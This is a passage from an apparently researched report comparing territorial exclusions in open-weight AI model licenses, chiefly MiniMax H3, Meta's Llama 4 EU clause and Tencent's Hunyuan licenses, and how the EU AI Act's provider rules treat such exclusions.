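There may also be a commercial reason. In September 2026, 江 argued that Chinese developers are turning their open-model licenses into a source of foreign revenue. A price war in China has left little profit there, while foreign customers pay several times as much for similar services. For two years Chinese companies won foreign users by giving away their weights, and by mid-2026 their models handled over 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for access to language models. But the revenue went to whoever owned the servers that ran the models.

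The clearest example is Kimi K3, a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. Anyone may download it and use it inside their own business or products. But a company that sells access to models, and has made more than $20 million from those sales over 12 months, must sign a separate contract before offering K3. This requirement covers the big American cloud providers. In late August, unnamed sources said Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, although the talks were at an early stage.

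M3's license also has a $20 million threshold, based on the annual revenue of the product or service that uses the model. Below that threshold, businesses can use M3 commercially without a separate agreement, but they must notify MiniMax once and display the words "Built with MiniMax M3".

Not every Chinese developer has taken this route. Zhipu, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.3-Flash in August under the MIT license. 江 attributes the difference to how the companies earn money. Zhipu got 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its own platform and API, so it gains if developers get to know its models through the free weights and some later become customers. A developer that depends on other companies to host its models has to set its price in the license.

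MiniMax may have reason to restrict H3's weights even though, on that reasoning, its growing service revenue should make it fairly unconcerned about releasing them. Its own platform and business services brought in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, or 63.4% of its revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier, growth that MiniMax attributes partly to more API calls. But MiniMax may see free weights as advertising for a language model and as competition for a video service, because video is expensive to generate and a studio that can run H3 on its own machines may never need the API again.

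The exclusion does have commercial advantages. A three-person advertising studio in Berlin, though far below the $20 million line, still has to pay for hosted access or get permission. MiniMax also had a reseller for commercial licenses within a month of the release. It told shareholders that H3's open weights were "widening the paths for enterprise deployment", which suggests it saw the release partly as a way to win business customers.

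Still, revenue does not explain the choice of countries very well. Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland are rich markets, yet MiniMax lets small businesses there use H3 for free. If it had wanted to push wealthy customers toward the API, it would have had reason to exclude those countries too. A company can charge users abroad without a territorial term, as the licenses for K3 and M3 show. And if applicants in the excluded markets really do get free access automatically, the exclusion does not make them pay for H3.

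Outsiders cannot measure how much the exclusion is worth to MiniMax, because the company reports revenue only for mainland China and the rest of the world, not for the four excluded markets or for H3. MiniMax is not known to have linked the exclusion to revenue, so the commercial motive remains an inference from its incentives.

According to 박, the South China Morning Post took a view closer to MiniMax's own. It described Chinese AI companies as tightening their licenses in major markets while copyright lawsuits over training data and generated content multiply. This view fits the American exclusion best, because the lawsuit, the ruling and MiniMax's explanation are all on record there. Commercial interest more likely explains why MiniMax kept the API open everywhere and set a revenue limit.

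MiniMax may have copied the other three exclusions from Tencent, which had already left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of licenses for its Hunyuan models. If MiniMax's lawyers started from that list, the United States was the only market they added. It is also the only one for which MiniMax gives a specific reason.

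## Which earlier open-weight licenses excluded jurisdictions?

Meta appears to have been the first large developer to exclude a major market from an open-weight license. In September 2024 it withheld its image-reading Llama models from people and companies in the European Union. Tencent excluded the EU that November and added the UK and South Korea a month later, and Huawei excluded the EU in 2025. No open-weight license before H3's appears to have excluded the United States.

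### An option in the GPL

A free software license could exclude countries long before anyone published model weights. In June 1991 the Free Software Foundation issued version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the Linux kernel later adopted. The GPL lets anyone run, change and share a program, provided they share it on the same terms. If patents or copyrighted interfaces restrict the program in certain countries, Section 8 lets the original copyright holder name those countries and permit distribution only in and among the others.

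The option made sense because patents are national. Until September 2000, RSA encryption was patented in the United States but not in Europe. A programmer in Finland who wrote an RSA program could have used section 8 to exclude the United States while letting people elsewhere keep sharing it. Copyrighted interfaces were also a worry at the time. In 1990 an American court had ruled that a rival infringed copyright by copying the menus of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet.

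Section 8 is much narrower than the territorial terms in AI licenses. It limits only distribution, and the GPL does not restrict running a program. An American who obtained the Finnish program could have run it without breaking the license, though doing so might have infringed the patent. The author also needs an existing patent or copyright obstacle in the country, so uncertainty about future regulation would not qualify.

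Few authors seem to have used the option, and the Free Software Foundation left it out of version 3 in 2007.

### Meta's announcement in July 2024

On 17 July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal model in its open-weight Llama family of language models in the coming months, but not in the EU. The model would take in pictures as well as text. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

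Meta was concerned mainly about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and less about the AI Act. It had planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's handling of personal data in the EU, asked it in June to wait, and Meta paused the plan.

This explains Meta's annoyance with European regulators better than it explains the exclusion. The dispute was about what Meta could train on, and withholding a finished model from Europeans does not change its training data. Meta also intended to release the multimodal models in the UK, which has nearly the same privacy law, because it found regulation there less uncertain. It released Llama 3.1, a text-only model, in the EU on 23 July, although text can contain personal data too.

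A stronger argument for caution is that if a model can reproduce facts about a real person, its weights may contain personal data. Distributing them in the EU could then break privacy law, even if the model was trained elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, gave this idea some support in December 2024 when it advised that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous. But the argument also applies to text models, so it can't fully explain why Meta treated images differently.

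The exclusion was also useful to Meta in its lobbying. On 19 September 2024 Meta published an open letter, signed by the heads of companies such as Spotify and Ericsson, warning that Europe would lose access to open and multimodal AI if regulation was inconsistent. The exclusion in Llama 3.2, released six days later, was an example of that loss.

### The Llama clause

Llama 3.2 consisted of two small text models and two larger ones that could also read images. The exclusion of Europeans from the larger two does not appear in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). Section 1(a) grants a "worldwide" license to use, copy, change and distribute the models. Under the agreement, users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary. This provision was necessary because Europeans were allowed to use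 the two text models.

Meta put the exclusion in a separate document, the Acceptable Use Policy, which the agreement incorporates. Most of the policy lists things that users promise not to do with Llama, from spam to weapons development. The EU clause comes after the list and withdraws the rights in section 1(a) for the multimodal models, rather than adding another promise.

Meta reused the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, changing only the version number. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), those rights "are not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU, or a company with its principal place of business there. A person's domicile is roughly their permanent home, and a company's principal place of business is roughly its headquarters.

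Permission therefore depends much more on who the user is than on where the computer is. A German who takes a laptop to Tokyo for a week still has no license for Llama 4, while an American student who spends a semester in Rome probably keeps one. People who live in the UK, Norway and Switzerland have the same rights as people in the US, because those countries are outside the EU.

Read literally, Meta's clause also does not apply to some European organizations. A ministry in Paris or a public university in Warsaw is neither an individual nor, in the ordinary sense, a company, and the clause has no general phrase such as "or other entity" that would cover them. The agreement does use "entity" when it defines the licensee. Meta may not have intended this gap, and a cautious university lawyer would be unlikely to rely on it.

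The second sentence of the clause exempts "end users of a product or service that incorporates any such multimodal models". A shopper in Madrid can therefore use an American company's app that translates labels with Llama 4. The exemption is less clear for a programmer in Madrid who builds an app on an American company's hosted copy of Llama 4, because she is both a customer of that service and a developer, and the clause excludes developers.

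### What Meta let foreign companies do in the EU

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, on its developer site, makes the clause considerably milder than it looks. It allows a company with its principal place of business outside the EU to sell products containing the multimodal models inside the EU, in line with its usual practice elsewhere, and the company's European customers may use those products.

A company based outside the EU may also have the work done in Europe. For example, programmers in a Seattle firm's Dublin office can fine-tune Llama 4 for it. An employee who lives in the EU may use the models for such an employer, but not for a personal project.

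The American subsidiary of a French company may use the models, because Meta looks at the subsidiary's own principal place of business. The French parent may not take part in development or distribution, but it could presumably still buy the finished product from its subsidiary, since Meta allows EU customers of non-EU companies to use what they buy.

These answers make the privacy explanation much less convincing. If the privacy risk came from the weights reaching Europe, Meta would have had reason to stop the Seattle firm from shipping an app containing Llama 4 to customers in Lyon, but it expressly permits this. The clause makes more sense as a way for Meta to avoid licensing the models directly to Europeans while other companies bring them to the EU and deal with European law themselves. This doesn't settle whether the clause would have protected Meta legally.

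The result was especially hard on European developers. A Berlin start-up could not build a Llama 4 product for its own city, even though an American start-up could sell one there.

### Why Llama 3.1 escaped and Llama 4 did not

The clause applies only to multimodal models, which at first limited its effects. Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, all text-only, so a European company could use any of them, including the largest, with 405 billion parameters.

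Llama 3.2's geographic restriction covered only the two image-reading models in the release. Meta had built them by adding an image component to existing Llama 3.1 language models, whose weights it left unchanged while training that component. A company in Milan could therefore use essentially the same language model without the image component, losing only the ability to ask questions about pictures.

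Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, was a text model again, so the EU restriction had nothing to apply to. Meta still lists the model's policy among those containing the restriction. Presumably Meta copied the clause from the previous policy.

Llama 4 had no text-only edition that Europeans could use instead. Meta trained both of its models, Scout and Maverick, on text and images together from the start. Because the clause depends on a model's abilities rather than its use, a law firm in Milan that wanted Llama 4 only to summarize contracts still had no license. Meta had changed only the number in the clause, but the restriction now kept Europeans from using the whole new generation, where in 2024 it had denied them one feature.

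The same thing would happen with any developer that moved to multimodal training, as most of the large ones have.

### Has Meta changed its position?

Meta's original difficulty with the privacy regulators eased soon after it released Llama 4. In May 2025 the Irish commission let the training plan go ahead, after Meta improved its notices to users and made it easier to object. A German court refused to stop the plan, and Meta began training on European users' public posts at the end of that month. But Meta kept the Llama clause, and its developer site, which now also offers models from 2026, still lists the restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

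Meta decides on exceptions privately, case by case. Researchers, universities, government agencies and others can send it a detailed request if the license forbids their plans or they are unsure whether it does. In September 2025, Meta also announced that it would make Llama available to the governments of France, Germany and Italy and to EU and NATO institutions. This extended a program it had started in November 2024 for American national security agencies, and addressed a different obstacle, the use policy's ban on military work, which applies to everyone. Neither step changed the public clause or helped ordinary companies in the EU.

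Meta made a larger change with its next family of models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the open-source Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The Milan law firm can therefore download Glimmer and use it for anything lawful. Two years earlier, Meta had said it could not offer this kind of model in the EU.

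Two months later Meta published the weights of a much larger multimodal model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes its new Muse Model License only as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. The announcement names no excluded region, but the license could still exclude some, since MiniMax's launch post for H3 did not name any either.

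The list of companies that offer the model to customers is better evidence. It includes Nebius, a Dutch company (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Under the Llama 4 clause, a Dutch company could not host the model without special permission. Nebius may well have that permission, because Meta has committed up to $27 billion to it. Still, Meta seems to have dropped the EU exclusion for Muse, and it has certainly dropped it for Glimmer.

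Meta has not explained the reversal, and it still disagrees with EU regulators. It declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which MiniMax has signed. Meta now withholds its strongest technology from developers in every region. Constantin quotes its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" for reasons of safety and capability.

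### Tencent's Hunyuan licenses

Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, seems to have first included a territorial restriction in its license for Hunyuan-Large, a text model released in November 2024. That license excluded only the EU. Less than a month later, Tencent released HunyuanVideo under a license that excluded more jurisdictions.

The HunyuanVideo license from Tencent (2024), dated 3 December, opens with a notice that the agreement "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". The notice limits the agreement to the "Territory", which the license defines as the whole world except those three places.

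Section 5 of Tencent's license forbids using, reproducing, modifying, distributing or displaying the model or its output outside the Territory, and states that any such use is unlicensed. Use outside the Territory is also the first item in the list of prohibited uses at the end of the license. MiniMax adopted this arrangement for H3, with the same series of verbs and the same first item in the list.

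As with H3, a film student in Canada may make a clip but not show it in London. Llama's clause denies certain people rights to the model but doesn't limit where its outputs can be shown, so a Canadian who had Llama 4 describe a photograph could publish the description in Paris.

The term made at least one hobbyist in the EU hesitate after reading it. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for ComfyUI users, Arunderan asked whether they could make videos in the EU, where they lived, post them on YouTube and use them commercially, or should avoid the model entirely. They had heard a rumor, which may be false, that someone with a popular AI channel had taken down a Hunyuan video because of the license.

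Tencent later used the exclusion for quite different kinds of models. It appears in the license published on 21 January for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which makes three-dimensional objects for games and design (Tencent, 2025). The licenses for Hunyuan 3D 2.1, dated 13 June (Tencent, 2025), and for the image model Hunyuan Image 3.0, dated 28 September (Tencent, 2025), also include it.

Hunyuan-A13B, a language model from June 2025, also came with the same three exclusions. The next month Tencent released a smaller language model, Hunyuan-7B, also under the Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement, according to *Hunyuan*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are.

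Both 3D licenses have an unusually broad rule about who has agreed to them. Anyone who uses, changes or displays any part of the model, "including via any Hosted Service", counts as having accepted the terms. Tencent would treat a designer in Toronto who makes a 3D model of a chair on somebody else's website as having agreed to the license, even if she downloaded nothing and never saw the terms.

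Tencent and Meta also restrict use by large companies. Tencent requires a separate license for any company whose products had more than 100 million monthly users when the model came out. Meta's threshold for Llama 3.2 is 700 million.

Tencent was still using the exclusion in January 2026. That month it released HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct, a version of the image model that can edit pictures on request, under the license it had written the previous September.

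The licenses give no reason for the three exclusions, and the state of the law in December 2024 only partly explains them. The EU's AI Act had been in force since August. South Korea's parliament passed its own general AI law on 26 December, three weeks after the HunyuanVideo license, so Tencent's lawyers could have anticipated it. The UK had no such law and was not close to passing one.

Tencent probably had one standard agreement and filled in a new product name each time, since it excluded South Korea even from a tool for making three-dimensional furniture. In September 2024, South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexually explicit deepfakes, which might have worried the publisher of a video model but would not explain excluding the country from a furniture tool. If MiniMax copied Tencent's list, that would help explain MiniMax's vagueness about the UK and South Korea.

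### Huawei, and the absence of the United States

At the end of June 2025, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it had trained on its own chips. Like an earlier license, this one excludes only the EU. Users must agree not to download, install, run, modify or otherwise use the model there, directly or indirectly.

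Huawei's rule, like Tencent's, depends on where someone uses the model, not where they are from. An engineer from Singapore could not use Pangu on a business trip to Madrid. The words "directly or indirectly" might also cover someone in Europe who sends questions to a copy running in Singapore. Pangu generates only text, so concerns about generated images and video can't explain its restriction either.

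All of these companies excluded the EU, but nobody before MiniMax seems to have excluded the United States from an open-weight license. Meta could hardly have excluded it, since the company and its main customers are American. The Chinese developers had a strong commercial reason to keep American users, who were among the most active in adopting their models. They also faced less new legislation there, because the United States has no general AI law like the EU's. The danger for MiniMax came from copyright owners who had already sued it, so its American exclusion resembles section 8 of the GPL, which also dealt with other people's rights in particular countries.

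Many licenses exclude some countries indirectly, through trade rules. The Llama 3.2 agreement, for instance, requires users to obey "trade compliance laws and regulations", which include American sanctions. These can prevent a company from supplying the model to someone in Iran or North Korea. A government imposes this restriction, and it would apply even if Meta deleted the clause, whereas the publisher chooses which places a territorial term excludes and can change them.

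### The open-source objection

Meta called Llama open source for years, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term, repeatedly objected. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative accuses Meta of trying to redefine open source for its own benefit and asks the community to unite against Meta's "open washing". It holds that open source should mean unrestricted use.

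After the release of Llama 4, a commenter on the organization's forum compared the EU clause with section 1(a), which grants a "worldwide" license, and wrote that "Europeans are excluded". The two provisions look contradictory, but legally they probably aren't, since a contract can grant something in general and take part of it back elsewhere. Still, a developer could understandably stop reading at "worldwide" and miss the exclusion.

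Like H3's ban, Llama's EU clause fails the Open Source Definition because it discriminates against a group, in this case the roughly 450 million people domiciled in the EU. Llama's license would fail even without that clause, because it also limits use by very large companies and lists forbidden uses. One public license database lists Meta's Llama 4 policy as "Proprietary Free" and Tencent's image license as "Source-available".

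Meta explained the EU clause by pointing to regulators whose decisions it could not predict. It responds to the question of whether Llama is open source by describing the license as "a bespoke commercial license that balances open access to the models with responsibility", without saying yes or no.

The first part may be a good reason for a company to hold something back, but it doesn't make the result open source, because the definition makes no exception for legal risk. The Open Source Initiative's notes on the definition address a similar problem, national export controls. They allow a license to remind people to obey such laws but not to include the restrictions in its own terms. Otherwise the license would continue to exclude users in a country after the law had changed, as Llama 4's license still excludes Europeans.

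Defenders of territorial terms could cite version 2 of the GPL, which the Open Source Initiative approves even though section 8 lets an author exclude countries. This is their best precedent, but section 8 is much narrower than Meta's clause. Most authors don't use it, so programs under the GPL normally have no excluded countries, and an author who does use it still can't forbid anyone to run the program. Meta's clause is part of every Llama 4 license and takes away the right to use the model at all.

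Muse Glimmer avoids this dispute because the Open Source Initiative has approved its license, Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's headline called the model open source, though strictly speaking even that is doubtful. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which also requires developers to release their training code and describe their training data in detail.

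## How does the H3 ban differ from Meta's and Tencent's?

MiniMax's ban is almost the same as Tencent's, but it also covers the United States. Both depend on where someone uses the model, whereas Meta's depends on where the person or company is based. A German tourist in Tokyo may therefore run H3 but not Llama 4, and the reverse is true for an American at home in Ohio.

### The terms side by side

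The table compares the H3 license, as Atlas Cloud quotes and summarizes it, with Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and Tencent's September 2025 license for Hunyuan Image 3.0.

| | Llama 4 (Meta) | Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent) | H3 (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded markets | EU | EU, UK, South Korea | EU, UK, South Korea, US |
| What triggers the exclusion | A person's domicile or a company's principal place of business | The place where someone uses, copies, changes, distributes or displays the model | The same as Tencent's |
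| End users of a product | Exempt, even in the EU | Exempt from the distribution conditions, but not from the ban | No known exemption; whoever offers the product must pass the ban on |
| Outputs | No territorial limit | No use or display in the excluded markets | The same as Tencent's |
| Route to an exception | Email to Meta, which decides case by case | None for the excluded markets | Application to MiniMax, or a commercial license from Comfy |
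| Stated reason | Unpredictable European regulation | None in the license | The Hollywood lawsuit for the US; changing rules on generated video for the rest |

Tencent's exemption for end users is much weaker than Meta's. It covers anyone who receives the model "as part of an integrated end user product", but exempts them only from section 3, which has rules such as passing on a copy of the license. The territorial ban in section 5 still applies, so a Londoner who installs a drawing program that includes Hunyuan has no permission to run the model.

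MiniMax also requires developers to pass on a ban that Tencent doesn't. Developers who build on Hunyuan must include sections 5(a) and 5(b) in their agreements with users, but the ban on showing Outputs abroad is in section 5(c). They must still pass on the ban on running the model abroad, because it is the first item in a list of prohibited uses that 5(a) incorporates. A Toronto company with a Hunyuan picture app must therefore tell its customers not to use the app in London, but needn't tell them not to show their pictures there. H3's equivalent rule covers all of section V, so the company would have to pass on both bans if its app used H3.

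Tencent's license is stricter than MiniMax's about hosted models. It counts pictures made "via a Hosted Service" as Outputs, so even a designer who makes one on somebody else's Hunyuan website is not allowed to show it in London. Tencent may have separate terms for its own paid service that override this. MiniMax openly offers its API as the way around the H3 ban.

Only MiniMax's license includes a way to request an exception to the regional ban. In section II, MiniMax promises to "continuously evaluate the applicable laws" and invites people in the excluded regions to ask for a license, according to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Open Source Weights*. Meta offers a way to request one on its developer site instead. Tencent invites requests only from companies with more than 100 million monthly users. It could still agree to license a researcher in Seoul, but its license doesn't mention such requests.

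### Five users under three licenses

The following examples show how the differences affect particular users, all of whom use the downloaded weights without separate permission.

A freelance designer in Berlin who runs Meta's, Tencent's or MiniMax's model at home has no license to do so. Meta withholds the rights from "an individual domiciled in" the EU, while Tencent forbids use "outside the Territory" and MiniMax forbids it "outside the Applicable Territory". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lets EU residents use Llama for work if they are "directly employed by a non-EU based company", but a freelancer is not an employee, so having American clients probably wouldn't qualify her.

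An American studio that rents servers in Japan may use Llama 4, because its principal place of business is outside the EU. Meta's restriction doesn't depend on where the servers are, so the studio could also rent them in Frankfurt. The studio may also use Hunyuan on its Japanese servers, since Tencent permits use in both the United States and Japan, but it could not run Hunyuan on servers in Frankfurt.

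Under the H3 license, it is unclear whether "use" happens where a studio's staff type prompts or where the servers run, but the ban on displaying "any of their Outputs or results" makes the answer largely irrelevant. If someone opens the finished clip on a monitor in Los Angeles, the studio has displayed an Output in the United States. Renting servers abroad therefore helps only if the people who watch and use the clips are abroad too.

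If the studio had a Tokyo office that made commercials for Japanese television, that office could do all of that work within the license. It would have to download the files in Japan, because copying them in Los Angeles first would "reproduce" the model there. MiniMax might still object because the studio is American, but V.4 does not mention a studio's ownership or headquarters.

Meta's policy denies the Llama 4 license to "a company with a principal place of business in" the EU, so the French subsidiary of an American firm has no license for work it does in Paris. The American parent may use Llama 4, but Meta adds that "EU based affiliates may not be involved in such development or distribution." Meta would let the parent's own employees do the same work in a Paris office, so permission depends on which company employs the staff.

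The policy does not define "principal place of business", which leaves some room for argument. American courts usually place it where a company's senior managers direct the business. A subsidiary incorporated in France but run entirely from Chicago might therefore qualify for Llama 4, though an ordinary French subsidiary with its own managers would not.

Under Tencent's license, it makes no difference whether a Paris subsidiary has an American parent. Tencent defines the licensee as any "natural person or legal entity" that uses the model, so the subsidiary has no license in Paris but gets one if it sends its staff to the parent's office in Chicago. Sending them to Chicago wouldn't work for H3, because its license also excludes the US. The staff would have to go somewhere like Geneva, and they could not bring the clips back to Paris.

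Only Meta's license covers a Brazilian company that sells an app to customers in South Korea, because it excludes neither country. Tencent permits distribution "exclusively in the Territory", which does not include South Korea. The company would have a weak argument that it does nothing in South Korea if it kept the model on a server in São Paulo and sent customers only finished pictures. Tencent's rules count a hosted service as distribution, and the customers would still be displaying Outputs in South Korea.

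The result is the same under the H3 license, since the company may not "distribute, or display" Outputs there. The company could switch to MiniMax's hosted API, or ask Comfy for an Enterprise license, which is offered to teams that build the model into a product. But Comfy's licenses exclude "inference-as-a-service", which means running the model for other people on request. An app in which Korean customers type their own prompts comes close to that, so the company would need Comfy to confirm whether the license covers the app before paying for it.

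A German citizen who lives in Singapore can use all three models there, though her right to use Llama 4 is less certain if her stay is temporary. None of the licenses mentions citizenship, but Meta's excludes individuals "domiciled in" the EU and does not define the term. In the English legal tradition, people generally keep their old domicile until they settle somewhere else indefinitely. If she has settled in Singapore for good, she is no longer domiciled in Germany. If her employer has sent her there for two years and she plans to return to Munich, she may still be.

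Under both Tencent's and MiniMax's licenses, her permission depends on where she travels, regardless of her plans. She loses permission to run H3 if she takes her laptop to Munich for Christmas. Even if she stays in Singapore, she may not email a clip made with H3 to her parents in Munich, because that would distribute an Output in the EU.

### Where someone is based and where they act

Meta's test rules out two of these five users, Tencent's rules out three, and MiniMax's rules out four if the American studio brings its clips home. The Brazilian company shows most clearly why the choice of test matters. It isn't based in an excluded market and need not have staff or computers in one, but it loses its license for the app because its customers are in Korea. A domicile test couldn't exclude it for that reason, because such a test depends only on where the company is based.

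A domicile test also excludes some people whom a location test would allow. The Berlin freelancer cannot get a Llama 4 license by working from Zurich for a month, although she could run H3 or Hunyuan there. To qualify for Llama, she would have to move out of the EU permanently or take a job with a company based outside it.

Domicile is also easier to check than place of use. Meta could ask people where they live when they download the model, and most of the answers would stay true for years. A rule based on place of use has to be applied to each use separately, so some uses of a single download can be permitted and others forbidden.

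A ban based on where a model is used is fairer to local developers than one based on where the developer is headquartered. Meta's license lets an American company offer an app built on its model in Madrid but doesn't let a Spanish start-up do the same, whereas Tencent's and MiniMax's licenses forbid both. The drawback is that customers in Madrid can't get the American company's app either.

H3's license words its ban on Outputs almost the same way as Tencent's, but the ban matters much more because MiniMax added one country, the United States, to Tencent's list of excluded markets. The change affects many people outside those markets. A Canadian artist who used Hunyuan could still sell pictures in the United States, the main foreign market for many Canadians. With a downloaded copy of H3, the artist would need separate permission to show the work there.

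### What MiniMax added to Tencent's text

MiniMax almost certainly worked from Tencent's license or a closely related one, because the two licenses share much more than the territorial term. Tencent "claims no rights in Outputs You generate", and MiniMax "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate". Both licenses forbid using the model or its Outputs to improve any other AI model, and both choose Hong Kong law and courts. Both also encourage users to label their products "Powered by" the model and to publish a blog post about it, a request that two legal teams would be unlikely to come up with independently.

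This makes it much more likely that the UK and South Korea are in the H3 license because they were in the text MiniMax started from. MiniMax could still have removed them, as it removed or rewrote other parts. For example, it replaced Tencent's threshold of 100 million monthly users with one of $20 million in yearly revenue, which affects many more companies. Tencent requires developers to state clearly that it has no connection with their products, while MiniMax requires them to display the name "MiniMax H3" in commercial products.

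H3's ban has the same basic design as Tencent's, including the location test and the restriction on Outputs. Unlike both earlier licenses, H3's also excludes the United States, invites applications for permission in section II, requires the ban on Outputs to be passed down to users, and sets detailed duties to prevent abuse.

These additions make H3's ban, as written, broader than Tencent's but easier to get out of. A hobbyist in Seoul starts without a license for either model. The hobbyist can apply for an H3 license by filling in a form, and will get one if MiniMax's head of developer relations is right that approval is automatic, whereas Hunyuan has no such form.

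### Was H3 the first open-weight model closed to Americans?

Some users and reporters treated H3's exclusion of the United States as unprecedented. One user, Shinku, wrote on the download page that H3 was "probably the first model prohibited in USA". Nobody in that discussion confirmed or refuted the guess.

The Chinese technology site 快科技 covered the release on 3 August under the headline that MiniMax H3 "bans Americans". It reported that Chinese open models are usually available worldwide and that any restrictions usually concern commercial use. That fairly describes what Americans were used to, but it overlooks Tencent and Huawei, whose territorial terms had already excluded Europeans for well over a year.

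H3 is probably the first well-known model with a license that excludes Americans, since Meta's, Tencent's and Huawei's licenses did not. But many developers write their own licenses, so a more obscure model may have excluded Americans earlier. Some American companies had also lost access to earlier models because of their size. Tencent's license did not name the United States, but its limit on monthly users shut out the largest American technology companies unless they got a separate license.

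"Closed to Americans" is less accurate than "first". The license depends on location, so an American living in São Paulo may use H3 there, but a Brazilian student in Boston may not. Even Americans in the US can apply for a license, as 快科技 itself pointed out later in its article. H3 was soon no longer the only such case, because H3-Image has the same exclusions.

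## Does excluding a market free the publisher from its laws?

Excluding a market frees a publisher from that market's laws only if the publisher stays out of it. MiniMax still sells access to H3 in all four excluded markets through its hosted API. But a territorial term can help a publisher even if users ignore it, because it can change who has to answer to regulators. If a Toronto company violates the license by selling an H3-based app in Germany, European officials have to decide whether MiniMax or the Toronto company is responsible for the model.

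### The European rule for excluded models

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for a general-purpose AI model on the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and placed it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, explains how it interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

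A model counts as placed on the market once someone supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Paragraph 53's examples include uploading the model for the first time to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market", offering it through an API or a cloud service, and building it into a chatbot or phone app that Europeans can use. A developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is still the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take over MiniMax's duties by hosting H3.

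Models can also reach the EU inside other companies' products. Suppose a developer first supplies its model in Canada, and a Canadian company builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the app goes on sale there, so that every model used in the EU has to comply with the Act. The original developer normally counts as the provider, even though it never did business in Germany.

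Under an exception in paragraph 59, the developer is not the provider if it has excluded, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use on the EU market, including its use in products intended for that market. The Canadian company then becomes the provider of the model as well as of its own app.

*EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, suggests that the exception could be a safe harbor for developers outside the EU, who could release certain models only in certain regions and avoid the Act's duties. It also notes that the Commission does not explain how a developer should declare the exclusion.

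Meta's clause for Llama 4 would probably fail this test. Meta lets companies based outside the EU sell products containing Llama 4 there, and paragraph 59 requires the developer to rule such products out. Tencent's license fits much better, because it forbids all use and distribution in the EU, with no exception for foreign companies. But Tencent wrote its first exclusions in 2024, before the guidelines existed, so it can't have designed them around paragraph 59. MiniMax published its license a year after the guidelines and could have had the paragraph in mind, though the company doesn't mention it in its explanation.

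### Has MiniMax excluded the EU clearly enough?

Section V.4 of the H3 license forbids using or distributing the model in the EU, and companies that build on H3 must pass the ban on to their customers. The Toronto company could hardly argue that the license was unclear about use in the EU.

MiniMax's API is open to Europeans, and the Commission lists offering a model through an API as an example of placing it on the market. MiniMax therefore appears to be H3's provider in the EU regardless of the license for the weights. Paragraph 59 applies to developers whose model first reached other companies outside the EU, but MiniMax launched H3 three days before it published the weights. If Europeans could buy access from the first day, H3 was already on the EU market when the license appeared.

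MiniMax would have a weak argument that the two versions are different models. The download lacks the prompt system and the 2K part, and its weights are distilled from a slower version. But according to Paul, Weiss, the Commission counts development after the main training run as part of the same model's life. That would normally include a distilled copy that MiniMax made from its own model.

A developer that offered no API in the EU would have a better case, but the guidelines don't settle whether a license clause is enough when Europeans can still download the files. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", so a company that refuses permission for any use in Germany can argue that it supplies nothing for use there. The guidelines also refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, which treats an online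 offer as made in the EU if the seller targets buyers there. One sign of targeting is where the seller is willing to deliver, and a license that expressly excludes the EU suggests that the developer isn't targeting Europeans.

On the other hand, the example in paragraph 53 depends on direct download in the EU and doesn't mention the license terms. A regulator could reasonably doubt that an exclusion is unequivocal if the developer lets anyone in Germany download the files. Blocking European downloads would be much better evidence than a license clause alone.

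MiniMax has also weakened the exclusion by inviting Europeans to apply for a license, apparently with automatic approval. Once it licenses a studio in Berlin to run the weights, it has knowingly supplied them for use in the EU.

The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The exception in paragraph 59 is the Commission's own addition to the Act's definition of a provider. The court might decide that a developer cannot avoid its duties by excluding the EU in its license. It might also decide that a developer that never supplied the EU was not the provider, whether or not its license excluded the EU. Until the court rules, developers can plan around the guidelines because the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on them.

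### Is H3 a general-purpose AI model?

These duties apply only if H3 is a general-purpose AI model. Under the Commission's indicative test, the model must have been trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and be able to generate language or make images or video from text.

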